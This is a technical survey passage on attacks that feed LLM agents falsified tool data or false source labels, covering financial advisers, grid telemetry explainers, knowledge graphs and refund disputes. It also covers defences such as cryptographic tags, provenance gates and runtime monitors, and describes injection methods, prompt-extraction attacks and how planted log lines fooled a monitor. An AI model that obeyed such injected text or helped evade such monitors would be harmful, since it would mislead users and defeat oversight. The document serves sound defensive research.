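The measures a company uses to judge recommendations can miss wrong ones. *Sell Me This Stock* tested eight models as financial advisers in 23-turn conversations, once with clean tool data and once with manipulated data. With the manipulated data, the agents recommended products that did not fit the user's stated risk profile in 65 to 99 percent of turns, but their quality scores stayed nearly the same. When the agents cited a risk score, they repeated the manipulated number 80 percent of the time, and none of them questioned the data in 1,840 turns.

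In *AgentDrift*, which appears to be an earlier version of the study with seven models, Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) replaced each risk score *r*, on a scale from 1 to 5, with 6 − *r*, so a speculative stock with a score of 5 appeared as a 1. They altered figures for volatility and past losses to match, and added misleading headlines and a highly leveraged fund with a displayed risk of 1. This differs from a label attack because the numbers themselves were false.

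The quality score missed the problem because of what it measures. It adds up the relevance of the recommended stocks and gives more weight to those near the top of the list:

DCG = rel(1)/log₂2 + rel(2)/log₂3 + rel(3)/log₂4 + …

Here rel(*k*) is the relevance grade of the stock in position *k*. Dividing the total by the highest possible total gives the final score, NDCG. Each stock has the same grade for every user, regardless of how much risk the user will accept. If a safe stock and a risky one both have a grade of 3, swapping them leaves the score unchanged. Similarly, a check on values misses a label swap because it doesn't include the labels.

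Wu and colleagues then set the relevance of any stock above the user's risk limit to zero. With this change, scores under manipulation averaged 51 to 74 percent of their clean level, depending on the model. The revised score exposed much of the harm, but it requires risk ratings that the attacker has not altered.

In the earlier version, agents often made unsuitable recommendations even with clean data, partly because they had only ten stocks to choose from. They recommended at least one product above the user's risk limit in 46 to 78 percent of turns with clean data, compared with 65 to 93 percent with manipulated data.

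One variant changed only the headlines and left the numbers true. The agents' recommendations still shifted by a statistically significant amount, and the monitors that checked the numbers for consistency detected nothing. This variant is closer to a label attack, although it changed the content of the news and left its source unchanged.

### A telemetry field that names the source

The most relevant experiment for industrial operations is in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026). The assumed attacker controls only the text field that names an observation's source, and can't change any number, read the system prompt or reach the model another way.

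The system consists of a numerical controller and a language model called the explainer. The controller estimates electricity demand from German grid data and adjusts generation. The explainer receives the reading and the controller's estimate and action, then writes a sentence telling a human operator why the controller acted. The explainer also receives the source field, so whoever writes that field can add text to the model's input.

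Such access is realistic because the field often contains text from other systems. The text may come from the tags that industrial control systems use to name their measuring points, or from an outside data broker. An attacker could break into one of these systems or, without a break-in, register their own data source and choose its name.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini by putting five standard kinds of injected instruction into the field. Instructions to reveal earlier parts of the prompt worked on all three models and exposed details such as the assumed capacity of the grid. Other kinds worked on only some of the models. The paper does not make clear how many times each attack was run, and its two presentations of the results disagree in places, so only the general finding is safe to use. The models are also several generations old.

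This study shows that an attacker can influence a model through a source field even when every number is protected. A range check on the readings would not examine that field. Raval and colleagues suggest, but did not test, restricting the field to a fixed list of permitted names. That should stop injected commands, but an attacker could still replace one permitted name with another.

The study did not test such a replacement. Its attacker wrote commands in the source field, not a believable false source such as the name of a different meter. The attack also targeted the explainer, so the results do not show that a false source can make the controller change generation. An operator who trusted the explanation might make a mistake, but the experiment involved no operators.

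A believable false label could affect a controller that gives more weight to some sources than others. In an invented example, the controller's current estimate of demand is *m* = 52,000 megawatts (MW) and a new reading is *o* = 52,600 MW. A common way to combine them is

new estimate = *m* + *K*(*o* − *m*), where *K* = *s*²/(*s*² + *r*²).

Here *s* is the uncertainty of the current estimate and *r* is the typical error of the source. With *s* = 300 MW, the label determines how far the estimate moves.

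| Source label on the same reading | Typical error *r* | Weight *K* | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data broker's estimate | 600 MW | 0.2 | 52,120 MW |
| Calibrated meter | 100 MW | 0.9 | 52,540 MW |

Relabelling the broker's estimate as a meter reading raises the controller's own estimate by 420 MW, even though the broker's figure stays the same. The controller in the study used one error setting for all readings, so relabelling would not have affected it.

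### Shared databases

An insider can alter labels without special tools if the agents' database lets too many people write to it. In the knowledge graph that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tampered with, the agents' tools used a shared database session without separate permissions for each user, so anyone with an authenticated session could change the graph as well as query it. An outsider could do the same by persuading one of these users to run a prepared query, or by corrupting the process that loads data into the graph.

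The changes can be tiny. Five of the six attack scenarios together added 19 entries to the graph's 42 million, and the sixth added none. In one scenario, the researchers added a false version 99.0.1 of an internal software package and gave it a web address they controlled. When asked about the package, an agent reported 99.0.1 as the latest version. It also presented an invented package called `identity-client-v2` as the next-generation replacement, because the name suggested an official successor. A real attacker would not have needed to tamper with the registry that distributes the genuine package.

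These attacks falsify facts, not labels, but the researchers list missing provenance for individual entries as one of the conditions that make a system vulnerable. Without it, an agent can cite only the company's own graph as its source, whether an entry is genuine or invented. An insider with the same access could presumably also edit a stored source label, although the experiments did not try this. Read-only access closed the direct route into the graph, but it would not repair false data that arrived through the loading process.

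### Vendors, contributors and customers

Most outsiders can write only where their role allows. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around such people, including vendors, contributors to software projects, and buyers and sellers in a marketplace. Before the agent starts work, the attacker plants text in a place their role normally controls. They know how the environment is organised but not the exact task, and they can't see private records or change anyone else's data. In this benchmark, the runtime and the tools are assumed to be trustworthy.

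Its 90 cases cover office work, software maintenance and marketplace disputes. In one case, the user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to base the refund on the platform's order record. The record authorises $899.99. The buyer's evidence contains a claim for $1,074.99, which includes a $175 repair cost.

To support this claim, the buyer can, for example, tell the agent to refund the higher amount or write that the displayed $899.99 excludes the repair allowance. The second statement works like a false source label because it leaves the genuine figure unchanged but changes what the agent thinks the figure measures.

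Attacks of this second type, which misrepresent an observation, were harder to filter out. With a defence that detects and removes injected text, they succeeded 9.5 percent of the time, compared with 2.4 percent for attacks that directly stated the attacker's desired outcome. False claims about the current situation, such as a wrong authorised total, succeeded 12.1 percent of the time. Restricting which tools the agent may call had little effect, because the agent still called the correct refund tool but with the wrong amount. Attacks succeeded 15.4 percent of the time with this restriction and 17.0 percent without any defence. Newer models have since replaced all five that were tested.

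The source labels in these cases can all be true. The buyer's evidence is correctly labeled as the buyer's, and the agent errs by letting it decide something that the user reserved for the order record. A buyer who could make the evidence look like part of that record might do better, because the agent would no longer have a reason to discount it. The forged maintainer's comment that led coding agents to run a stranger's command is an example of this stronger attack in software maintenance.

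### Demonstrated and plausible attacks

The experiments in finance and operations tested attacks that resemble a label change but differ from it in important ways.

| Setting | Demonstrated in tests | Plausible but not tested in these studies |
|---|---|---|
| Market news | Models sell shares after false stories | A genuine price or report carries a false source and causes a trade |
| Payments | A look-alike server returns correct quotes and misuses what it learns | A correct balance carries a false source and causes a payment |
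| Financial advice | Falsified risk data leads to unsuitable recommendations | True data with a false source leads to unsuitable recommendations |
| Telemetry | Commands in a source field make an explainer reveal data | An ordinary but false source name changes a control decision |
| Knowledge graphs | Invented or edited facts mislead agents | A true fact with a false origin misleads agents |
| Marketplaces | Buyers' false claims change some refunds | A buyer's claim imitates the platform's own record |

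Industry lists of risks also belong in the right-hand column. *Tool Chain Manipulation and Injection*, from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, describes scenarios in which payments go to an attacker's account and loans are approved because of falsely low risk scores. It reports no experiments.

No study in this section changed only the source labels on genuine financial or operational values and counted the decisions that followed. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment for finance, although one could easily go unnoticed in so new a field. Two kinds of test came close. The replay tests described earlier gave banking agents genuine results from the wrong task, but this changed the value as well as the label. The tests with readings from the wrong router measured whether a checker would accept the evidence, not whether an agent would act on it.

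The treasury example suggests a simple test that could fill the gap. Researchers could give an agent two records, set the payment between the two figures, and swap the labels in half of the trials. The ledger should hold the larger figure half the time, so that a model that merely prefers larger balances does not appear to be following the labels. An agent that applied its rule perfectly would reverse its decision after every swap. A high rate of wrong payments in the swapped trials would therefore indicate that the agent was following its rule, and using a better model would not lower that rate.

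## Binding a label to its record with cryptography

No reader can authenticate text that an attacker can copy, so protecting against a label swap requires software to check a cryptographic tag before the model receives the record. How much protection the tag gives depends on which data it covers and who creates it.

### Building the tag

Suppose the treasury server and the agent's runtime share a secret key *k*, and the attacker controls the gateway between them. The server could begin by giving every field its own message authentication code (MAC):

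MAC(*k*, 3.1), MAC(*k*, ledger), MAC(*k*, 4.2), MAC(*k*, forecast).

The attacker swaps the two labels along with their tags. The runtime recomputes the four tags, finds that all four match, and passes on a record of 4.2 million from the bank ledger. Each tag proves that the server wrote that field at some time, but no tag connects its field to the others.

A single tag over the value *v* and the label *s* connects them:

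*t* = MAC(*k*, (*v*, *s*)).

The server now issues one tag for (3.1, ledger) and one for (4.2, forecast). To complete the swap, the attacker needs a tag for (4.2, ledger), which the server has not issued and nobody can compute without the key.

If the ledger held 4.2 million on some earlier day and the attacker kept that record, its tag is still valid. The same is true of the record of Monday's genuine balance of 4.6 million. The tag therefore has to cover the time *τ* at which the server read the balance, and the runtime has to reject any record older than, say, an hour.

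A record can become outdated within an hour. If the ledger held 4.6 million at 10:00 and a payment of 1.5 million left at 10:20, the 10:00 record would still pass the check at 10:30. If the company has several accounts, the attacker could also answer a question about one with the current balance of another. Zhi and colleagues' agents made this kind of mistake when they cancelled the wrong order based on a genuine status report.

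To stop the exchange of accounts, the tag must also cover *r*, which consists of the request's identifier and the account it asked about. Identifiers are often plain counters that start again with each session, so an old record might happen to match. The runtime therefore adds a one-time number *n* (a nonce), a long random number that it creates for one request and accepts once. The final formula is

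*t* = MAC(*k*, enc(*v*, *s*, *τ*, *r*, *n*)),

where enc is a fixed way of turning the five items into bytes. On receiving a record, the runtime recomputes *t*, confirms that *τ* is recent and that *r* and *n* belong to a request still awaiting an answer, and then crosses *n* off its list.

| What the tag covers | Swapped labels | Monday's balance on Wednesday | Another account's balance | The 10:00 balance at 10:30 |
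|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value and label separately | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Value and label together | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| The same, plus time | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| The same, plus request | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted if the identifier repeats |
| The same, plus one-time number | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

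The time and the request are needed even with the one-time number, which shows only that the record was not made before the request. The time reveals whether an attacker held back a genuine answer for hours, and the request reveals whether the attacker forwarded the number with a request for a different account. *τ* must be the time of the reading, not of the tagging, because otherwise a server that answers from a cache could put a fresh tag, with the right one-time number, on Monday's balance.

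### One fixed way of writing the record

A tag is computed from exact bytes, so reordering the fields or writing 3100000 as 3.1e6 changes it, just as it would change a hash, even though the meaning is the same. Either difference would make the runtime reject a genuine balance.

The opposite error, in which two different records produce the same bytes, is more dangerous. If a program joins the value and the account number without a separator, a balance of 4.2 in account 17 becomes "4.217", and so does a balance of 4.21 in account 7. The same tag is valid for both records, so an attacker can move the boundary between value and account number without having the key. *Warrant Certificate Authorities (WCA)* (Bondar, 2026), a draft standard for signing tool results, avoids this by placing a four-byte length before each field.

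*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) encodes structured records with sorted field names and only whole numbers, so amounts of money appear in cents. Zheng and Yang do not claim that their encoder fully implements RFC 8785, the public standard for writing JSON in one fixed form. They say a production system would also need an explicit rule for Unicode, because it can encode some accented letters in more than one way.

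### Binding single fields

An agent rarely passes on a whole record. It might assemble a payment by taking the amount from an invoice and the account number from a supplier register. A tag on the invoice does not show which field of the payment came from that invoice.

The system that Zheng and Yang propose, also called CONTINUITY, therefore attaches a signed list of claims to the proposed action. Each claim has the form

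(path, source identifier, H(value)),

where the path is a field's exact location in the action, such as `/action/parameters/amount_cents`, and H is a hash function. A trusted provenance service signs the list. Before the action goes ahead, a verifier follows each path, hashes the value it finds there and compares the result with the claim. If someone has changed the amount, the hashes differ. If someone has exchanged the source identifiers of two claims, the signature on the list fails. The path matters as well, because without it a tax figure from the invoice could move into the payment amount with its source and hash intact.

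This strictness causes a difficulty because honest software also changes values. In one of Zheng and Yang's examples, a policy check approves a payment to "merchant 9", and a program called an adapter must replace that alias with a bank account. A compromised adapter could insert an attacker's account and sign the result. The signature would be valid, but it would prove only that the adapter produced the payment. CONTINUITY accepts the change only if a trusted directory has also signed a statement that covers both the alias and the account. The adapter cannot produce that statement, but the company now has to trust the directory.

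CONTINUITY also ties each key to a role, so an adapter's key may not be used to sign claims about sources. The treasury equivalent would give the ledger and the forecasting system separate keys and accept a ledger label only if it was signed with the ledger's key. A value from an outside source needs a separate signed permission before it can fill a protected field. This rule governs what a source may justify, not whether the label is true.

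Zheng and Yang tested the design on 2,560 simulated attacks, made up of 32 kinds of fault in four settings with 20 variations each. None caused a harmful action, compared with 65.6 percent under the strongest incomplete combination of controls. All 700 ordinary tasks went through, and the median time for the whole process was about 7 milliseconds. However, the researchers wrote both the faults and the checks, and no language model took part, so the perfect score shows that the program does what its design requires. Zheng and Yang decline to treat it as an estimate of real-world risk. The verifier also cannot check whether the signed account of what the model read is complete, so the surrounding runtime has to guarantee that.

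### Tagging a result as it arrives

Most websites and email senders will not tag their content at the source. *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) proposes creating the tag on the agent's side when a tool returns its result. In the paper's example, an attacker hides an instruction in the image of a company logo in an email signature. A text filter cannot detect the instruction, which becomes readable only when a tool decodes the image.

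All tool calls in this design pass through a trusted layer of MCP software. The layer holds a key that it never gives to the agents. When a tool returns, the layer computes

tag = HMAC(*k*, (content, tool, trust level, origin note, earlier results used)),

where HMAC is a common kind of MAC. Anything from a decoding tool gets the trust level "untrusted", and so does any result built on untrusted material. An agent receives only a handle, which is a reference number that the layer can look up.

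The layer also records which results depended on which others, a record called the lineage. It lists the untrusted results that have entered each agent's session, including those that arrive in messages from another agent. When an agent tries to send an email or export data, the layer looks up the handles, recomputes the tags and traces the dependencies back, ignoring anything the agent claims about its sources. It blocks the call if it finds any untrusted material.

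In tests, the untrusted label survived up to ten honest relays between agents, and the layer blocked the dangerous call each time. The layer also blocked the call when a compromised relay rewrote the content or changed the label to "trusted", because the tag no longer matched, and when the relay stripped the tag, because the call then had no valid label.

Yocam and colleagues also tested a relay that, instead of forging a label, presented a genuine "trusted" label from an unrelated configuration file and left out the decoded instruction that had actually prompted the call. The tag was valid because the label did belong to that file, so the substitution was visible only in the lineage. This attack succeeded when lineage tracking was switched off. Switching off the tags instead allowed a forged label to succeed, but only against a remote verifier that could not consult the lineage.

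| Protection in use | Genuine label from another result | Forged label sent to a remote verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Tags and lineage | Blocked | Blocked |
| Lineage only | Blocked | Succeeded |
| Tags only | Succeeded | Blocked |

Across 24 hidden instructions, the undefended system leaked secrets every time, a keyword filter and a pattern-matching filter each let through 62.5 percent, and the full design let through none. A simple tracker with unsigned labels also stopped all 24 within a single trusted system. A company whose agents all run under one runtime may therefore gain little from the cryptography, but a company that passes labels through other parties' agents needs it. The cryptography adds little delay, since creating and checking a tag took about 17 microseconds, compared with about 11 milliseconds for an ordinary tool call.

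The protection works only if the list of decoding tools is complete. When Yocam and colleagues left one off, its output counted as trusted and the attack succeeded. The layer also blocked one of three legitimate tasks, a payment that used a scanned invoice number, until they added a logged procedure for approving such values. It does not catch an instruction that an agent paraphrases through a channel outside the layer's control. These results come from a small test system with one logo and one small language model.

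Applied to the treasury, this scheme would detect a gateway or agent altering a record after the layer tagged it. Like Louck's memory monitor, it would not detect one record being swapped for another inside the treasury server, because both come from the same trusted tool. The formula also contains no timestamp or one-time number, so a remote verifier with only the tag could not tell that a record was old.

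### Accepting only answers to the agent's own questions

A runtime that keeps a reliable list of the calls it has sent can get some of the benefit of the request identifier without any new cryptography. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on recorded runs from the AgentDojo benchmark, without running an agent. The tests used MonPoly, a program that checks a log of events against precise rules about what must have happened earlier.

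One rule flagged any bank transfer to a payee who had not appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data. Compared with a rule that flagged every transfer, it reduced false alarms on harmless runs from 44 to 24 percent, while detection of successful attacks fell only from 79.2 to 70.0 percent. A similar rule for office tasks flagged emails to people who were not in the user's contacts or calendar.

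Both rules relied on the log, which an attacker can write to. Kekatos and colleagues added one line to each flagged run, naming the attacker's account or address in the layout of a directory entry. The monitor then counted the attacker as a known contact and dropped its warning in 94.0 percent of the 403 flagged banking runs and 99.0 percent of the 203 flagged office runs. Mentioning the same account or address in an ordinary sentence had no effect, so the error depended on the layout. Language models make a similar error when a comment imitates a record.

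Call–answer binding reduced the share of reversed verdicts to zero for both rules. With this binding, a payee counted as known only if the agent had issued a lookup and the answer to that lookup contained the payee. A planted line answers no outstanding lookup, so it no longer counted. The monitor caught the same number of attacks and raised the same number of false alarms as before. Restricting the rule to tool results had not helped, because a planted line can sit inside something that looks like a tool result. The office rule already had that restriction when it failed 99 percent of the time.

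The weak and strong versions of the rule gave identical results when there was no attacker, so a company that tested them only on ordinary traffic would have had no reason to choose the stronger one.

Kekatos and colleagues exclude two kinds of attacker from their claim. The first can forge both an answer and the matching lookup, for example by writing into the list of calls. The second has compromised the tool that the agent queries, so a real query returns a false record. The treasury swap falls into the second group if it happens on the server, because the agent did ask for both records. An attacker might also get into the account data without forging anything. The banking rule accepts anyone who has sent money to the account, so a payment of one cent could perhaps be enough. The study's four kinds of planted text did not include this case.

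### A draft standard for signed tool results

Signed results would be more useful if different companies' tools produced them in the same way. Bondar proposes a system modelled on the certificates that identify websites. An authority audits a data source, such as a court-records service, and certifies its public key for a particular field of knowledge. The source then signs every answer:

signature = Sign(private key, H(query, response, time, one-time number, agent identifier)).

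The signature covers the whole query, so nobody can attach the answer to a different question. It also covers the agent's identifier. If a faulty server delivers one company's balance to another company's agent, as the flaw in the TypeScript library for MCP allowed, the signed identifier will not match the agent that received the balance.

The certified key that verifies the signature determines the source label, which is not one of the five items. If the treasury server were the certified source, the words "bank ledger" would be part of its response, and the signature would protect them from changes after signing. The ledger and the forecast would each need their own key to be certified separately.

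The draft defines four Warrant Attestation Levels (WAL), so that companies can adopt the system in stages.

| Level | What it requires | Example of use in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| WAL-0 | Nothing | Exploratory research |
| WAL-1 | The runtime's provenance layer logs each source and response, with or without cryptographic checks | General information retrieval |
| WAL-2 | Sources sign their responses with certified keys, and the layer verifies them | Business intelligence |
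| WAL-3 | Every call goes through the layer and into a tamper-evident log, and the agent cannot influence what its sources store | Financial trading |

A label at WAL-1 can be merely claimed, since the only support it needs is the name that the layer wrote down, but at WAL-2 it is authenticated. The last condition in WAL-3 deals with a form of label laundering that valid signatures would make worse. An agent with permission to edit a certified database could write its own guess there, query the database and receive the guess back with a genuine signature. An automated search of a formal model found this loop in three steps. With the condition in place, the search found no such loop in the 286 states it explored. A company can meet the requirement by giving the agent read-only access, or use a substitute such as denying any authority to data the agent wrote.

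The draft is far from being a standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, hosts it as an Internet-Draft, which its own notice describes as work in progress. Bondar, the only author, submitted it independently in March 2026. Its intended status is informational, so even publication would not make it a standard. Version 00 was due to expire on 2 September 2026, and no later version seems to have followed. The four levels are a useful vocabulary, but a vendor that advertised "WAL-3" would be citing a scheme that nobody has adopted as a standard.

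### Choosing between MACs and signatures

The final formula works with either a MAC or a digital signature. Yocam and colleagues note that their method stays the same if a signature replaces the HMAC. The choice affects who can check a tag and what happens when someone steals a key.

| | MAC | Digital signature |
|---|---|---|
| Who can check a tag | Holders of the secret key | Anyone with the public key |
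| Who can create one | The same people | The holder of the private key |
| What each party must protect | Its copy of the secret key | The issuer protects the private key, and the others make sure they have the right public key |
| After a theft | Every party replaces the key | The issuer's certificate is withdrawn, and every checker has to find out |

A MAC is simple to run and suits a treasury server and a runtime that belong to the same company. In Yocam and colleagues' design, a single server process generates the key and never shares it. A MAC works less well as more parties need to check tags, because each of them could also forge one. If a bank shared one MAC key with a hundred customers, any customer could create a false balance that the other 99 would accept. A separate key for each customer would prevent this, but it would not show whether the bank or the customer had made a disputed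 tag.

Performance seldom decides the matter. Bondar gives speeds for Ed25519, a common signature method, that work out at about 14 microseconds to sign and 33 to verify. That is slower than the 8 or 9 microseconds Yocam and colleagues measured for each HMAC operation, but both are tiny beside a tool call. (The two sets of figures come from different computers.)

Signatures make keys easier to protect but harder to revoke. Bondar's draft requires certificate authorities to keep their keys in dedicated hardware, with the top-level key offline and under the control of several people, but only recommends such hardware for the sources that sign the answers. The provenance layer must check whether a certificate has been withdrawn before accepting a signature, but it may reuse the result of an earlier check for up to 24 hours. Someone who stole a bank's signing key could therefore have forged ledger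 balances accepted for most of a day after the bank reported the theft.

*One Signature Certificates* (Santesson, 2025), another draft, avoids revocation by creating a new key for each signature and destroying it immediately afterwards, so the key can't be stolen later. The certificate covers that one signed item and never expires. However, every record needs a new certificate, and the system that issues the certificates presumably becomes the more attractive target.

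### What a valid tag cannot show

A valid tag shows that someone with the key approved a particular combination of value and label, but not that the issuer is honest. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with signed software in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*. They built an MCP tool for reading scanned documents and signed it properly. The tool worked as advertised, but hidden code kept material from earlier calls and added it to the next request to a permitted destination. In one case, a salary sheet could be sent with an invoice.

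Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence that limits where a tool may send data, did not stop the leak in any of three trials under any of its seven configurations, though it blocked a direct transfer to an unapproved address when its network controls were on. The signature covered the hidden code along with the rest of the program, so checking the signature more carefully would not have helped.

Aun and colleagues respond by running each call in fresh copies of the tool, each of which receives only data that may be sent to its destination. They detected leaks in none of 153 attack runs, compared with 5.9 to 74.5 percent of runs under the alternatives. This design limits what a dishonest tool can disclose, but it doesn't stop the tool from returning a forecast as a ledger balance with a valid tag. The study covered only disclosure attacks.

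An honest issuer can also lose its key. The thief can then create tagged records that are indistinguishable from genuine ones. The damage depends on what the key was allowed to do. Zheng and Yang point out that theft of a key at the root of their system defeats every guarantee that depends on that key. Someone who steals an adapter's key can impersonate the adapter, but still has to get past the checks on sources and changed values. An insider can also get the server to tag a false label without stealing a key, by editing the source field in the treasury database before the server reads it.

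Finally, an honest and secure issuer can still be wrong. Suppose an update to the treasury server swaps two columns, so the server reads the forecast as the ledger balance. It will tag 4.2 million as today's ledger balance, with the current time and the correct one-time number, and every check in the formula will pass. The company can prevent this particular error by having the ledger system sign its own balances with a key that the treasury server does not hold.

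## Checking sources before an action is allowed

Authenticated labels protect a payment only if the system checks them before paying. An agent can receive a forecast and a ledger balance, both correctly labeled, then mistake the forecast for the balance while reasoning and pay on that basis. A gate in the runtime, between the model's proposal and the tool that would carry it out, can stop this payment by checking the labels in a table that the model cannot edit.

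### How a gate decides

A gate for the treasury payment works in four steps:

1. It lists the fields that the payment depends on.
2. It looks up the authenticated label of each field.
3. If a field combines several inputs, it gives the field the weakest of their labels.
4. It compares the labels with the company's rule for payments and blocks the payment if any field fails.

Suppose the ledger and the forecasting system each sign their own records, and the runtime has verified both signatures. A forged comment then causes the model to treat 4.2 million as the ledger balance and propose a payment of 4.0 million.

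| Field | Value | Label in the runtime's table | Source the rule requires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payee's account | Supplier's account | Supplier register | Supplier register | Pass |
| Amount | 4.0 million | Approved invoice | Approved invoice | Pass |
| Balance | 4.2 million | Cash forecast | Bank ledger, today | Block |

The comment misled the model but did not change the runtime's table, so the gate blocks the payment. If the model retries with the real ledger balance of 3.1 million, the label passes. The gate therefore also has to check that the balance covers the amount.

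The third row is easy to leave out because a payment tool normally takes only an account and an amount, and the balance only determines whether the agent calls the tool. A gate that checked only the call's arguments would find a registered supplier and an approved amount and allow the payment. The company can close this gap by making the balance record a required argument.

The weakest-label rule matters when the agent combines records. Suppose the agent adds 1.1 million of expected receipts from the forecast to the 3.1 million in the ledger and presents the total of 4.2 million as available cash. Part of that total comes from the forecast, so the total gets the forecast's label and fails the check. Xu and colleagues' rule for memories works the same way.

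Tracing a total to its sources is simple when ordinary software does the addition. When a language model writes the total, the runtime can't determine which inputs the model used. The safe assumption is that it used everything it had read, but then weak labels spread quickly. If each record has an independent 10 percent chance of coming from outside the company, an answer that draws on ten records has a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting an outside label. Most gates are therefore designed to identify the source of each value, and they differ mainly in how they do it.

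### Rules for each argument

A single rule for a whole tool call tends to block too much or too little. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a webpage and email the summary to their boss. The webpage has to supply the body of the email but must not supply the recipient. If the check rejects every call that the webpage influenced, the agent can't do the task. If it accepts them, an instruction planted in the page can redirect the email.

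In *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a gate called PACT that checks each argument separately and gives it one of six roles. Targets include recipients and web addresses, and content includes the text of a message. The other roles cover commands, credentials, the selection of objects, and settings that change a tool's behaviour. Text from a webpage may fill a content argument but not a target.

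Each value has a tag with three parts: the set of its origins *O*, its trust level *τ* and a list *B* of conditions that it still has to meet. When the agent combines two values, PACT merges their tags:

merge(⟨*O*₁, *τ*₁, *B*₁⟩, ⟨*O*₂, *τ*₂, *B*₂⟩) = ⟨*O*₁ ∪ *O*₂, min(*τ*₁, *τ*₂), *B*₁ ∪ *B*₂⟩.

When two values are combined, the result keeps every origin and condition of both and takes the lower trust level. Before a call, PACT checks that each argument has enough trust for its role, has no forbidden origin and has met its conditions. A trusted procedure can remove one specific objection to using a value in one role, but the value's origins stay on record.

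The forbidden origins are the useful part for the treasury. The ledger balance and the forecast both come from a tool, so they could easily have the same trust level, in which case the minimum trust level would not separate them. A rule could still forbid the forecast as an origin for the balance if the labels are detailed enough to name the forecast.

Fan and colleagues first tested the rules with correct labels they supplied themselves. The test had 17 cases, nine legitimate and eight attacks. They compared PACT with their own simplified versions of CaMeL and FIDES, another system that tracks trust labels.

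| Gate | Legitimate calls allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| FIDES | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| CaMeL | 33.3% | 100% |
| PACT | 100% | 100% |

In a related test, PACT blocked only 80 percent of attacks when it did not carry origins from one tool call to the next.

Outside the laboratory, nobody supplies correct labels, so PACT assigns each tool's output a default trust level and infers where an argument came from by matching text, applying rules of thumb and, in unclear cases, querying a language model. On 20 real MCP tools, it inferred the source correctly 77.4 percent of the time and the argument's role 87.1 percent of the time. Setting the trust level of a tool's output too low blocks legitimate work, while setting it too high can let an attacker's value pass as a trusted one, which Fan and colleagues consider the most important remaining failure.

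With inferred labels on the AgentDojo tasks, PACT still stopped every attack on the three strongest of five models, and agents completed 8 to 16 percentage points more tasks than with CaMeL. But there were only 27 attack tasks, and the three models had resisted the equivalent of 24 to 26 of them without any defence, so PACT stopped only one to three more. For the other two models, the paper reports 96.3 percent security in its text but 100 percent in its table.

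### Matching values to permitted origins

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that checks a value against the texts of permitted sources, without inferring how the model produced it. The gate accepts the value only if it appears in those texts as a whole string, not as part of a longer one. If the texts mention only notevil.com, for example, the gate rejects evil.com.

ROPE permits three kinds of origin: the user's request, an authenticated source named in the request, and protected fields in the user's records. Before the agent reads anything from outside, a language model called the router reads the request and chooses a rule for each sensitive argument. If the user writes "send the summary back to Lily", the router can permit an address from Lily's authenticated email. The rules then stay fixed, and ordinary software enforces them.

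The platform that delivers a record supplies its label, such as an email's verified sender or the account behind a transaction. ROPE's labeller never uses the wording of a record to decide where it came from, so rewording an attack can't change the label. But this protection depends on the platform's stamps being true. If a mail system wrongly stamps an attacker's message with Lily's identity, the attacker's address passes as hers, and no later check corrects the mistake. The same problem would occur if the treasury server wrote the stamps and mislabelled the forecast.

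Matching shows only that a value exists in a permitted source. If the company's supplier register is a permitted source, an attacker may still be able to redirect a payment from one registered supplier to another. Matching can also reject correct values. ROPE, for example, refuses the correct total of two invoices if the total appears in neither of them.

Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks that agents can't plan fully in advance. Attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini succeeded 49.6 percent of the time without a defence and 0.3 percent of the time with ROPE. When no attack was present, the agent completed 46.7 percent of tasks without a defence, 36.7 percent with ROPE, and 18.3 percent with DRIFT, which holds the agent to a plan made from the user's request. Attacks that an optimiser had tuned against ROPE did little better than the standard ones.

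A weak router can loosen the rules too much. Across the 60 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 loosened two default rules, while Gemini 3 Flash loosened 67, and 5.8 percent of attacks then succeeded. When ROPE ignored every change that loosened a default, no attack succeeded with any of the four routers, but the agent completed only 15.0 to 18.3 percent of tasks with the three cheaper ones.

Across two benchmarks, 51 of the standard attacks got past ROPE. In 23 of them, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, which no gate on tool calls can prevent. Another 21 put harmful content, such as a phishing link, into a message to a legitimate recipient. In the other seven, the user had left a sensitive value to be set entirely by text that the attacker could write.

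### Source data reported by the agent

PACT and ROPE get their labels from outside the agent. Getting labels from the agent itself is convenient because it requires no special platform, but an attacker may already have misled the agent. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) still uses the agent's own reports as a starting point. The system instructs the agent to state, for each argument, which earlier tool result or request supplied the value and whether the agent copied, derived or generated it.

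Agent-Sentry then applies up to three checks. A classifier compares the pattern of sources and actions with patterns from earlier runs. If the classifier's result is unclear, an allowlist accepts values that appeared in legitimate runs, as long as a trusted source supplied them this time. A language model judges the remaining cases against the user's request.

In one of the tests, users sometimes wanted to email lily.white@gmail.com, and in other runs an attacker told the agent to email the same address. An allowlist that checks only addresses has to accept both emails or reject both. Agent-Sentry detected that the address in the attack came from a tool result, passed the decision to the judge and blocked the email because the user had not asked for one.

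The agent's reports can be false, so the system checks them against the text. If the agent claims to have copied an account number from the user's request, the number must appear there. The system also searches earlier results from untrusted tools for the same value. These checks work for copied values, but a false report about a derived value is harder to detect because the value may not appear in any source. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that their checks reduce the system's dependence on the agent's reports but don't remove it.

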